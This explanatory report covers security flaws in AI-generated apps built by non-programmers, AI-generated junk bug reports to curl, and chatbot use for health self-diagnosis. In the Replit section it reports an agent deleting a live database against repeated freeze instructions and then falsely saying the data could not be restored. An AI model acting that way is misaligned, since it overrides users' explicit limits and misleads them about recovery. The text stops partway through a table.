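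These estimates are rough. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* says the survey covered 132 people in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked them to choose from bands of 20 percentage points, starting with 0–20%. If the company averaged the midpoints of those bands, someone who did no new work would have counted as 10%.

OpenAI (2025) surveyed 9,000 workers at about 100 organisations (Asianet Newsable, 2025) and reported that 75% of users could now complete tasks they previously could not. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Saves Workers Up to an Hour a Day, OpenAI Report Finds* lists coding, spreadsheet automation and building AI agents among these tasks. It also reports that coding-related messages from people outside engineering, IT and research rose by 36% in six months.

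OpenAI's 75% is not comparable with Anthropic's 27%, because it is a share of people rather than of work. A worker who wrote one spreadsheet formula would count towards the 75%. OpenAI also sells the product, and people who ask a chatbot about code may never publish an application. LeadDev points out that OpenAI's report does not discuss the risks of letting non-developers write code.

There is little good data on who builds with app generators. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, but that criterion does not separate novices from experienced programmers who delegate everything to an agent. About 11% of the applications were live on the internet, so most had not reached the public in a form the researchers could find.

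### Less secure code, more confidence

The best-known experiment on assistants and security is now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five short programming tasks with security traps. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the internet. The table shows how many people in each group wrote secure code for four of the tasks.

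| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify the sender | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in the programming language C, gave mixed results. The unassisted group had only 14 people, so each person's result moves the group's figure by 7 percentage points. Across all five tasks, after allowing for experience, the odds of writing secure code were about half as high with the assistant, but the range of uncertainty just includes no difference.

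On every task, people with the assistant rated their own code as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most also tended to do worst. On the folder task, assisted people with insecure code gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, while those with secure code gave it 1.5. People with no security experience copied 25% of the assistant's suggestions for the database task, compared with 7% for people who had some. (On the signing task there was hardly any such difference.)

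Everyone had to do the same tasks, so the experiment measured how assistance changes a given piece of work but could not show whether it leads people to take on new work. The participants were also not complete novices. Most were students, and they had to show that they could read simple code before taking part.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 professional developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot (running OpenAI's GPT-4o) and a different task without AI. The harder task was to connect an application to a user's Gmail account. Without AI, 10 of 22 developers got this working, compared with 20 of 22 with Copilot, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23.

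Copilot had no significant effect on security, because nobody's code was fully secure with or without it. But an insecure program can leak people's email only if it runs, and Copilot doubled the number of working but insecure programs, from 10 to 20, without making the code worse. The effect should be larger among novices, most of whom would get nothing working alone.

The researchers had told the developers that they would judge the code's security, yet only two deliberately asked Copilot about it. Afterwards, the researchers reopened the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code using security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases where the code allowed outdated encryption, but completely missed three kinds of flaw in the Gmail task. Asking for a security review therefore helps, but does not replace knowing what to look for.

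### What newer models have changed

Deng and colleagues tested whether newer models repeat old mistakes. They took 70 security flaws from real vibe-coded applications, restored each application to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature. The agents ran on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the researchers repeated each request three times.

| What the researchers used | Runs in which the flaw came back |
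|---|---|
| Mid-range model with a short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model, same request | 39.5% |
| Stronger model, same request | 26.2% |
| Mid-range model, told that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Mid-range model with extra security guidance | 11.9% |
| Mid-range model with detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The flaw did not reappear in about three-quarters of runs with a short request. That doesn't mean the newer models are three-quarters safer, because the researchers chose cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, and even the original agent might have got some of them right on a second attempt. They also looked only for the original flaw or a similar one, so they would have missed other kinds of flaw.

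Detailed technical instructions did more harm than using the weaker model. Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent followed the instructions literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. If so, someone with a little technical knowledge could get worse results than the clinic manager, who only says what the website should do.

In about a fifth of the runs in which the flaw came back, the agent had identified the risk in its working. It often added a warning or a comment to the code instead of fixing the problem. A developer could act on that, but the clinic manager may not understand it or may never open the file.

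Andročec's experiment suggests that people can get safer code without much expertise if someone supplies the right instructions. He gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 100 descriptions of applications, each with and without the same paragraph of security requirements, such as storing passwords safely and stopping users from reaching each other's data. With the paragraph, automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems overall and nearly 50% fewer serious problems in the agents' own code.

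A novice couldn't write that paragraph, but a platform could add it to every request. However, applications built with it relied on about twice as many outside packages, which somebody has to keep up to date. Nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit the problems the scanners reported, so the size of the real improvement is less certain.

### What researchers found in live applications

Deng and colleagues also audited 200 of the live applications in their collection. AI agents searched the code for flaws, and two researchers then checked each candidate by hand. They confirmed 1,186 flaws and found at least one in 91% of the applications. About two-thirds of the flaws were serious, and 64% of the applications did not properly control what each user could see or do.

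Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports a critical flaw in only 173 of the applications, or 16%, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. The scan also had no comparison group of similar applications written by people, so its figures don't show that vibe coding made security worse.

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli security firm Red Access searched for exposed data and found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. The exposed data included conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, a hospital's staff schedules, and a couple's hotel and dinner bookings for a holiday in Belgium.

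Reports disagree about how many of the assets held sensitive data. Axios puts the number at about 5,000. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) reports that about 5,000 looked corporate and just over 2,000 of those held sensitive information. PPC Land, citing *WIRED*, also reports that close to 2,000 applications exposed private data. If 2,000 is right, sensitive corporate data was exposed by about 0.5% of all the assets and about 40% of those that looked corporate. Most amateur applications may be harmless, but the ones people build for work often expose sensitive data.

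The platforms objected that making an application public is not necessarily a security failure. Base44 said that the owners of two of the supposedly exposed applications had made them public on purpose. The objection is fair for the 380,000 figure, but it hardly explains why patients' conversations were public. Researchers told Axios that some of the tools made applications public by default, and a novice might never learn that this setting can be changed.

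### Bad code or no competent review?

An exposed hospital application could have flawless code if the only mistake was leaving the application public. A better coding model would not necessarily prevent that mistake, but a competent colleague who looked at the settings probably would. Deng and colleagues traced how each of the 1,186 flaws they studied arose.

| How the flaw arose | Share of flaws | Example |
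|---|---|---|
| The agent left out a protection that nobody had asked for | 55.5% | A page displays outside text in a way that lets it run as code |
| The agent built something suitable only for a demonstration | 14.7% | The browser stores login tokens with almost no protection |
| The agent protected some parts and missed others | 9.3% | New functions require a key, but 11 older ones don't |
| The agent fixed an error by weakening security | 8.4% | A fixed password gets round a sign-in problem |
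| The agent left a security step to the user | 6.1% | The user publishes copies of the database along with the code |
| The agent never finished temporary code | 4.2% | A login page accepts any password |
| The agent relied on something that doesn't exist | 1.1% | The code calls an imaginary encryption function |
| The instructions were themselves unsafe | 0.8% | The instructions protect a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

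Deng and colleagues kept only flaws that AI had introduced, which is partly why agents seem to be to blame for almost everything in the table. They could also see unsafe instructions only when someone had saved them with the code. The table therefore can't show how much exposure users cause by themselves.

The two explanations also overlap, because a reviewer could have caught many of the agents' mistakes. For example, according to a comment beside the login code, it did not yet check passwords. Anyone who could read the code would have noticed, so either a better agent or a competent reviewer would have prevented that flaw.

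But ordinary developers are not a reliable safeguard. None of the 44 professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' study wrote fully secure code, even though they knew that security counted, and most thought their code was secure. A programmer who looked over the clinic's website would probably catch the login page that accepts any password, but might miss subtler flaws that only someone who knows about security would spot.

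### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database used by Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for the business software industry. By then, Lemkin had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building a service to match company founders with executives. Fortune (2025) described him as a software engineer, but SaaStr presents the project as vibe coding without a developer.

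Lemkin had declared a freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to change nothing. The agent then received empty results from the database and ran commands that erased the database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent wrote that it had panicked and that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it himself. The agent's claim of panic doesn't explain much, because a model can produce a plausible account of its own behaviour that has little to do with the cause.

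Several things had to go wrong. The agent ran destructive commands against clear instructions, which is a fault in the agent however expert the user is. Replit had also set up the project so that testing and the live service used the same database. According to SaaStr's account, the team never imagined this. An experienced developer would probably have asked where the test data was stored, and would not have relied on typed warnings to protect the only copy of any data.

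Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company said it would automatically separate test databases from live ones, make it easier to restore earlier versions, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Automatic separation protects users who don't know to ask for it.

Lemkin would probably not have built the matching service without the agent, so the project looks like a new use. But the deletion made him more careful. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he says the service was too complicated for him to debug and that he had left security until too late. SaaStr has since put five other applications into use without a developer, including a calculator that has produced more than 250,000 company valuations. Lemkin now recommends collecting as little personal data as possible,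 setting aside a month for each application, and having a developer with security experience review anything the public will use.

He could learn from the deletion because it was obvious. If a stranger had quietly copied the database instead, the application would have kept working, and he might have become more confident as the weeks passed without any apparent problem.

### What it costs open-source maintainers

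People who can't check an assistant's output can also pass the checking on to someone else. This happened to curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recounts in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that from April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who found genuine security flaws.

During 2025 the curl project received more and more reports of flaws that AI had made up. According to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, most AI-generated reports to curl were nonsense, and the maintainers had to spend a lot of time establishing that. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, wrote that many of the senders seemed to believe they were helping, and he blamed the marketing of AI. In a later announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*,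 the project instead blamed the bounty for encouraging people to make up problems in bad faith.

Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive. Suppose an assistant writes a report in two minutes, the report has a 1% chance of being right, and a real flaw earns £500. The sender makes £5 on average for two minutes' work. If the maintainers need an hour to check each report, they spend an average of 100 hours for every real flaw, and a sender who had to do that checking would give up.

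Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. It moved its reports to GitHub, decided that this was a mistake, and returned to its previous platform, HackerOne, on 1 March, still without payment (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). The reports then got much better, and their volume also rose (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Stenberg has since written that the junk reports are "practically gone". The share of reports that were real vulnerabilities went back up to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's summary of his post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*.

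The maintainers have more work than before. Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg in May as saying that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, at more than one a day, and that he was working longer hours than ever. In the invented example, raising the success rate from 1% to 15% cuts the checking time per real flaw from 100 hours to about 7. But if reports rise from 100 to 400 a year, total checking time still rises from 100 hours to 400.

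Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who only wanted the money, but that can't be the whole explanation. Nearly every report now shows signs of AI assistance, so people did not stop using AI. Stenberg's poll on the social network Mastodon found the same trend at dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. Better tools seem more likely to be the main cause.

Curl's experience supports the worry about people who can't check their own work, but it also shows that the problem can change quickly. The extra work in 2025 was mostly waste, while much of the extra work in 2026 leads to repairs that protect everyone who uses curl. That is a benefit as long as a small team can keep up and fix the flaws before attackers find them with similar tools.

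### Is amateur software worse than the alternative?

Most amateur software could be full of flaws and still do little harm. If a stranger breaks into a page that plans a holiday in Belgium, the couple may be embarrassed and the restaurant may lose a booking. Counting flaws treats a flaw in this page as equal to one in the hospital's conversation summaries, but harm also depends on what an application holds and who can reach it.

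Working without an application might also have been unsafe. A hospital employee who can't build one may keep the same notes in a spreadsheet and email it to colleagues. The spreadsheet could contain wrong formulas, and someone could send it to the wrong address. But it usually wouldn't be open to anyone who finds the link, whereas search engines index many of the exposed applications that Red Access found. Nobody seems to have measured which option leaks more data.

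SaaStr's own applications replaced different things. Its London event site used to run on Squarespace, a website builder. Lemkin says such companies have hundreds of engineers working full-time on security, so the old site was probably safer. Another application gives speakers feedback on proposals that staff used to review by hand. The valuation calculator may have replaced nothing, but people have used it a great deal, so even a new use with some risk could be worthwhile.

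Supporters of vibe coding can also argue that an assistant writes safer code than a novice would. This is very plausible with a 2026 model, although neither of the experiments with human coders tested it, since all their participants could already program. But without an assistant, most people who can't program would have bought a product, used a spreadsheet, hired someone or gone without, so code written by a novice is often the wrong comparison.

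We would learn more from a company that gave a randomly chosen half of its non-technical staff access to an app generator. After a year, someone would need to list every tool each group uses for work, including spreadsheets and paid services, and record whose data each tool holds, how many people the data covers and whether outsiders can access it. The company could also have a security expert review a random half of the new applications before release. Comparing serious flaws in the reviewed and unreviewed applications would show how many result from a lack of review.

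The assistant would not have increased this kind of harm if the staff with access to it exposed the data of no more people in total than the staff without it, even if they built dozens of applications and 91% of those had a flaw. If they exposed more people's data, the list would show whether the increase came from a few applications holding patient records or from hundreds holding very little data.

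## What happens when people use chatbots to diagnose themselves?

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain is in much the same position as the clinic manager with the booking website. They can tell whether the answer sounds sensible, but not whether it is right. But bad medical advice usually harms the person who asked for it, whereas flaws in the website mostly harm patients.

To work out whether this advice leads to more harm, we need to know who asks for it, what they ask about and what they do next. We know a fair amount about the people and their questions from surveys, but much less about what happens afterwards.

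### Who asks

About a third of American adults consult chatbots about their health. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March, and 32% said they had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a share of 34%, from a survey of 3,488 adults in June. In a second KFF poll, 29% said they asked at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

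The table breaks down the June survey, using figures from Pew Research Center's *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely* (2026).

| Age | Share who use chatbots for health | Education | Share | Income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 44% | College degree | 44% | Upper | 48% |
| 30–49 | 40% | Some college | 34% | Middle | 33% |
| 50–64 | 32% | High school or less | 23% | Lower | 28% |
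| 65 and over | 17% | | | | |

So chatbots attract richer and better-educated people, who usually find it easier to see a doctor. The second KFF poll found smaller gaps, and about three in ten people at every level of income and education asked at least monthly. Perhaps better-off people are more likely to have tried a chatbot but not much more likely to use one regularly.

According to Texas 2036, a policy organisation that used KFF's data, 40% of uninsured people had asked AI about their health, compared with 31% of insured people. The gap comes from questions about mental health, which 30% of uninsured people and 14% of insured people had asked. KFF found no difference for physical health. Uninsured people also tend to be younger, so age may explain part of the gap.

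A minority of users turn to chatbots because they can't get care. In KFF's first poll, 19% of users said the cost of a doctor was a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the second reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 or over. West Health and Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults in late 2025 (*Millions of Americans Now Consult AI*, 2026). Among recent users with incomes below $24,000, 32% said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

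Wanting a quick answer was by far the most common major reason for using chatbots in KFF's poll, given by 65% of users. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports on a medical journal commentary that treats the growth of chatbot use as a sign that people can't get care. That explanation fits a minority of users well.

Neither KFF nor Gallup published a comparison of users' health with other people's, so whether users are sicker is still unknown. Users are probably healthier on average because they are younger. But among people of the same age, users may be sicker, since people who feel ill have more to ask about.

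### What they ask about, and when

Many of the health questions people ask chatbots are not attempts at diagnosis. In the Gallup survey, 58% of recent users had asked about physical symptoms, but 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, 46% about the side effects of medicines and 44% about the meaning of medical information. Symptoms come up in a smaller share of conversations than of users. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which close to 20% of health conversations with AI involved assessing symptoms or discussing a condition. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that Americans also send ChatGPT nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance.

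OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If clinics open only on weekdays, those hours cover 27% of the week, and about 60% of the time that most people are awake falls outside them. The figure therefore suggests only some extra use in the evenings and at weekends, and OpenAI doesn't say whether questions about recipes or homework follow the same pattern. The Gallup survey is better evidence, because 42% of recent users said they had wanted help outside business hours.

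OpenAI also counted health messages from "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. It gives an average of more than 580,000 a week, although its table of states adds up to only about 555,000 for a whole month. On either count, they are a small part of the total. Wyoming has the highest share, at about 4%, and the state figures together imply a national share of around half of one per cent. The typical person asking ChatGPT about their health therefore lives fairly close to a hospital. But we can't say whether people in hospital deserts use ChatGPT more or less than others without knowing how many Americans live there.

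### What they do next

PBS describes an assistant school principal named Wilson, who sometimes works 70 hours a week. When she has an ailment, she asks ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether she should take time off to see a doctor or can just keep an eye on it. KFF found that 16% of all adults had used AI in the past year to help make this kind of decision about their physical health.

In the Gallup survey, 84% of recent users still saw a healthcare provider, but 14% said AI had led them to skip a visit. West Health puts this at about 14 million people, which doesn't fit its other figures. It estimates that 66 million adults have ever asked AI about their health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. Only people who had asked in the past month answered the question about skipped visits, so the estimate should be even lower.

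Chatbots also prompt people to act. In the same survey, 22% of recent users said that AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese's report on the survey for Gallup, adds that 11% had received advice they believed was unsafe. People presumably didn't follow advice they believed was unsafe, so that 11% may not include the bad advice that matters most.

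These answers can't show that the chatbot changed what people did, because people are guessing what they would have done without it. Wilson might have stayed at work anyway. People who skipped a visit and recovered may remember the advice as good, though they might have recovered whatever the chatbot said. People who skipped a visit and became seriously ill are less likely to answer surveys.

KFF found that 58% of people who asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor, but this does not show that the chatbot encouraged them to, since many may have planned to see one from the start. Young users were less likely to follow up. Of all adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked and not followed up, so about 58% of young users did not follow up, compared with 42% of users overall. That may have been reasonable if they were asking about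 minor matters, such as protein powder.

PBS concludes that AI has not stopped people from seeking professional care, because about eight in ten adults had consulted a professional in the past year. But that figure could include someone who saw a dentist in March and relied on a chatbot about a lump in June.

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that studies of whether people follow chatbots' advice rely mostly on what participants say they intend to do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions in which people chose to use Symptomate, a free online symptom checker. An advantage of this data is that users came with their own questions, but the records show only the care they planned to seek, not the care they got.

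### Cases of harm and help

*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice. In July, a Florida man who had suffered a blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. His lawsuit accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. In October, the family of a Seattle woman who died after tapering off her epilepsy medication sued, alleging that ChatGPT had given her dangerous and inaccurate advice.

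These are one side's claims, and even a complete record of the conversations would not show whether the chatbot changed what these people did. Without ChatGPT, the Florida man might have gone to hospital sooner, or he might still have waited, hoping the symptoms would pass. The Seattle woman may have already wanted to stop her medication when she asked.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and developed hallucinations. Doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, which had become very rare.

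The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning. But bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have misapplied an answer that wasn't about diet. He had also decided to give up chloride before he consulted ChatGPT, after reading about the dangers of salt. ChatGPT probably gave him the idea of using bromide, which would make this a new use, but one case can't show how often this happens.

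OpenAI's report includes a case with a better outcome. A woman in San Francisco told ChatGPT about her mother's sudden loss of vision, which the family in Indonesia had attributed to tiredness. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and later recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. OpenAI chose this example to promote its product, so the case is no more representative than the lawsuits.

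Chatbots can also cause unnecessary worry. Andrew Elnazir, a dentist, told Tanatarova that some patients arrive afraid they need a lot of dental work because of a chatbot's assessment of a photograph of their teeth. A dark spot in the photograph may be a stain rather than a cavity. Because these patients see a dentist, the dentist can correct the mistake.

### Why good test scores did not carry over

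A chatbot's medical knowledge helps users only if they give the chatbot the right facts and understand its reply. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an Oxford-led experiment with 1,298 people.

Doctors wrote ten short scenarios, such as one about a young man with a sudden, terrible headache. They agreed on which conditions might explain the symptoms in each scenario and what the person should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers then gave the scenarios directly to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time and chose the right action 56% of the time.

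Next, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of these models or any other source they liked, such as a search engine. Participants read a scenario, looked for help, and said what might be wrong and what they would do. Chatbot users named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in no more than 44.2%. They did no better than the people who chose their own source.

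The models performed well alone because the scenarios contained every fact they needed. Participants often left some of those facts out, as someone might mention a headache without saying that it came on within seconds. A doctor would ask about such details, but the models often answered without asking. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but participants often failed to pick it out from the other possibilities in the reply. Roughly half of the fall from 95% to 34.5% therefore came from what people told the chatbot, and the rest from how they interpreted its answers.

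The fall was much smaller for the choice of action, from 56% to about 44%. This choice matters because many people with chest pain don't need to know what is causing it as long as they go to hospital. But the models were poor at choosing an action even without a user involved.

These models are now old, and part of the problem can be fixed. Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots based on the company's Gemini model. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four had to ask questions before finishing, either from a doctor's standard list or of their own choosing.

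The four chatbots that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. In 72–78% of cases, their top five suggestions included the diagnosis a doctor had given. In a separate comparison, doctors who read the same conversations did worse than the AI, though the doctors couldn't ask questions of their own.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can overcome users' failure to volunteer information. But the researchers graded the chatbot's list of suggestions, while Bean and colleagues graded what people said after using a chatbot. A correct diagnosis listed fourth may not help much if the user worries about the first one. Only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a doctor's diagnosis, so the researchers couldn't grade the suggestions for the rest, including anyone who never saw a doctor. Some of the 1,228 already had their diagnosis when they talked to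 the chatbot, which could have influenced how they described their symptoms.

### Does the chatbot know when to send people to hospital?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the product's first independent safety test. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios and had three doctors decide how urgent each was. They then gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each scenario, changing details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance, and collected 960 answers.

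ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of its answers about emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it noted early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, it also recommended too much urgency in 65% of its answers about non-urgent cases.

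The widely known 52% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) point out that Ramaswamy's team made ChatGPT Health choose one of four lettered options and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team repeated an asthma scenario 25 times for each of five newer models, with and without the lettered options. The table shows how often the models recommended emergency care.

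| Model | Choosing a letter | Answering in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Three of the models gave the right advice when they answered in a sentence but the wrong advice when they had to choose a lettered option. Real users don't ask for a letter, so most of the apparent danger from these models came from the exam format.

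But this doesn't show that the models are safe. Across the study's 17 scenarios, switching to natural messages raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. When the researchers used the original team's own prompts, Claude Opus recommended emergency care in 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of a diabetic emergency. Removing the exam instructions from those prompts helped some models and made others worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because it wasn't available in Australia.

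Both teams sent single messages, so neither tested how a chatbot would respond after asking a few questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a more recent test of medical chatbots, argues that when someone says only that they feel dizzy, the best reply may be a few questions and a brief safety warning. A person who then mentions weakness on one side of the body needs emergency care, while one who had skipped lunch and soon felt better may only need to eat. A long answer that covers both possibilities leaves the user to decide which applies, and Bean's participants went wrong at that step.

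### What invented scenarios leave out

Random assignment lets Bean and colleagues compare chatbots fairly with other sources, but it removes the two choices that matter most for selection. The researchers decided who would use a chatbot and what problem each participant would ask about.

Suppose a chatbot gives poor advice to people who panic and good advice to everyone else. In the experiment, panicky people would make up the same share of each group. Real users will get worse advice than the experiment suggests if panicky people are more likely than others to consult the chatbot, and better advice if they tend to call an ambulance straight away instead.

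The experiment also can't measure whether people would have looked for help at all. Even if it shows that chatbots and search engines lead to equally good decisions, chatbots could still have a large total effect if they are so convenient that people consult them about symptoms they would once have ignored or taken to a doctor.

Participants also could not check how they felt. If a chatbot asks whether a headache is worse when lying down, a person with a real headache can find out, but a participant can only look for the answer in the scenario. But real patients may be frightened, embarrassed or keen to hear that nothing is wrong, so it isn't clear which group would do better.

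Breda and colleagues' participants had real symptoms, which solves part of this problem. But they had all agreed to talk to a chatbot, and the researchers compared one chatbot with another. Measuring the decision to consult a chatbot would require offering access at random, as the hospital trial in *Directional AI Advice* did.

### Compared with a search, a friend or no care

A chatbot can save one person and endanger another, depending on what each would have done without it. As an invented example, suppose that three groups of 20 people have a symptom that needs urgent care, and that 14 people in each group get to a hospital in time because they used the chatbot.

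| What they would have done without the chatbot | In time without it | In time with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen a doctor | 18 | 14 | −4 |
| Searched the web | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| Waited to see if it passed | 4 | 14 | +10 |

The chatbot does more good than harm if fewer than five in seven users would otherwise have seen a doctor and the rest would have waited. This assumes that people use it *instead* of a doctor. In the Gallup survey, 84% of recent users still saw a provider. Most of them had both the chatbot and a provider, so they belong in the first row only if the chatbot delayed their visit.

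A web search is the most common alternative. In KFF's poll, 68% of adults had looked for health information with a search engine in the past year, more than twice as many as had asked AI. Searching may also have kept some people away from doctors before chatbots existed. Breda and colleagues cite research in which a rise in searches for a symptom predicted fewer outpatient visits for the same problem. They also report that older online symptom checkers, which ask fixed questions, are only 20–40% accurate.

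The difference between searching and asking a chatbot is also shrinking. Raynes and Maese report that 55% of recent users had got health information from AI built into a search engine, such as Google's summaries. Bean's participants who chose their own source would probably see more AI answers today, so repeating the study would be less of a test of chatbots against ordinary search.

A friend's advice may be worse than either, or much better if the friend is a nurse. People can also repeat a friend's opinion to the chatbot. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health's odds of shifting towards less urgent advice were almost 12 times as high in scenarios where the symptoms were played down. So a husband who tells his wife that she only has indigestion could mislead her both directly and, if she repeats this to the chatbot,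 through its advice.

For someone with a doctor's appointment in six weeks, the most valuable answer a chatbot can give may be to see a doctor sooner, and the most dangerous is that they can cancel the appointment.

### Does it help people who can't see a doctor?

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT helps people when care is far away, closed for the night or hard to arrange. The opposing argument, which can also be true, is that these people have no doctor to correct its mistakes.

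In the example above, the chatbot fails 6 of every 20 people who need urgent care. Suppose a doctor later catches 4 of those 6 mistakes for people with regular care and none for people without it. People without regular care then suffer three times as many uncorrected mistakes. But they also gain the most from the chatbot if they would otherwise have waited, because it raises the number who reach hospital in time from 4 to 14 in every 20.

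There is fairly good evidence that chatbots reach underserved people, although these people are a minority of users. There is weaker evidence that chatbots give them good advice. Ramaswamy's team found no significant change in ChatGPT Health's advice when a scenario mentioned a barrier such as a lack of insurance or transport. That suggests the advice is no worse for underserved people, but advice to go to hospital is less useful to someone who can't get there.

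KFF's results support the worry that a doctor may not check what the chatbot said. Users under 30 are the most likely to say they have no doctor or couldn't get an appointment, and the least likely to follow up with a doctor. KFF did not report whether the users who had trouble seeing a doctor were the same ones who didn't follow up, or whether those who didn't follow up needed to.

The Gallup figure for skipped visits supports this worry less than it seems to, because people can only skip a visit if they could have seen a doctor. Most of that 14% probably had some access to care, so they belong in the first row of the table, where the chatbot can do harm even if it is fairly accurate. Some may have been poor people deciding whether a visit was worth the money, and a mistake would harm them most.

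The argument that a chatbot is better than nothing also depends on what the chatbot leads people to do. If it wrongly tells someone without a doctor to wait, they may be no worse off than if they had never asked. If it leads them to stop a medicine or swallow bromide, they could be much worse off. A chatbot for people without doctors could therefore advise them fairly freely on when to seek care, but should be much more careful with advice on treating themselves.

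## Are the heaviest users those least able to judge the answers?

A patient with no doctor has nobody to catch a chatbot's mistakes, so it matters whether these patients rely on chatbots more than other people do. More generally, do the people who rely most on AI know the least? The evidence seems contradictory, mainly because researchers have measured three different things: whether people want to use AI, whether they have used it, and how much they depend on it.

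### Knowing less and wanting it more

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) compared people's objective knowledge of AI, or AI literacy, with their willingness to use it. Across seven studies, people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it, although most people they polled expected the opposite. The table covers the first five studies. Its last column, calculated from their test statistics, shows how much of the variation in willingness is associated with AI literacy.

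| Study | Who took part | Measure of willingness | Variation explained |
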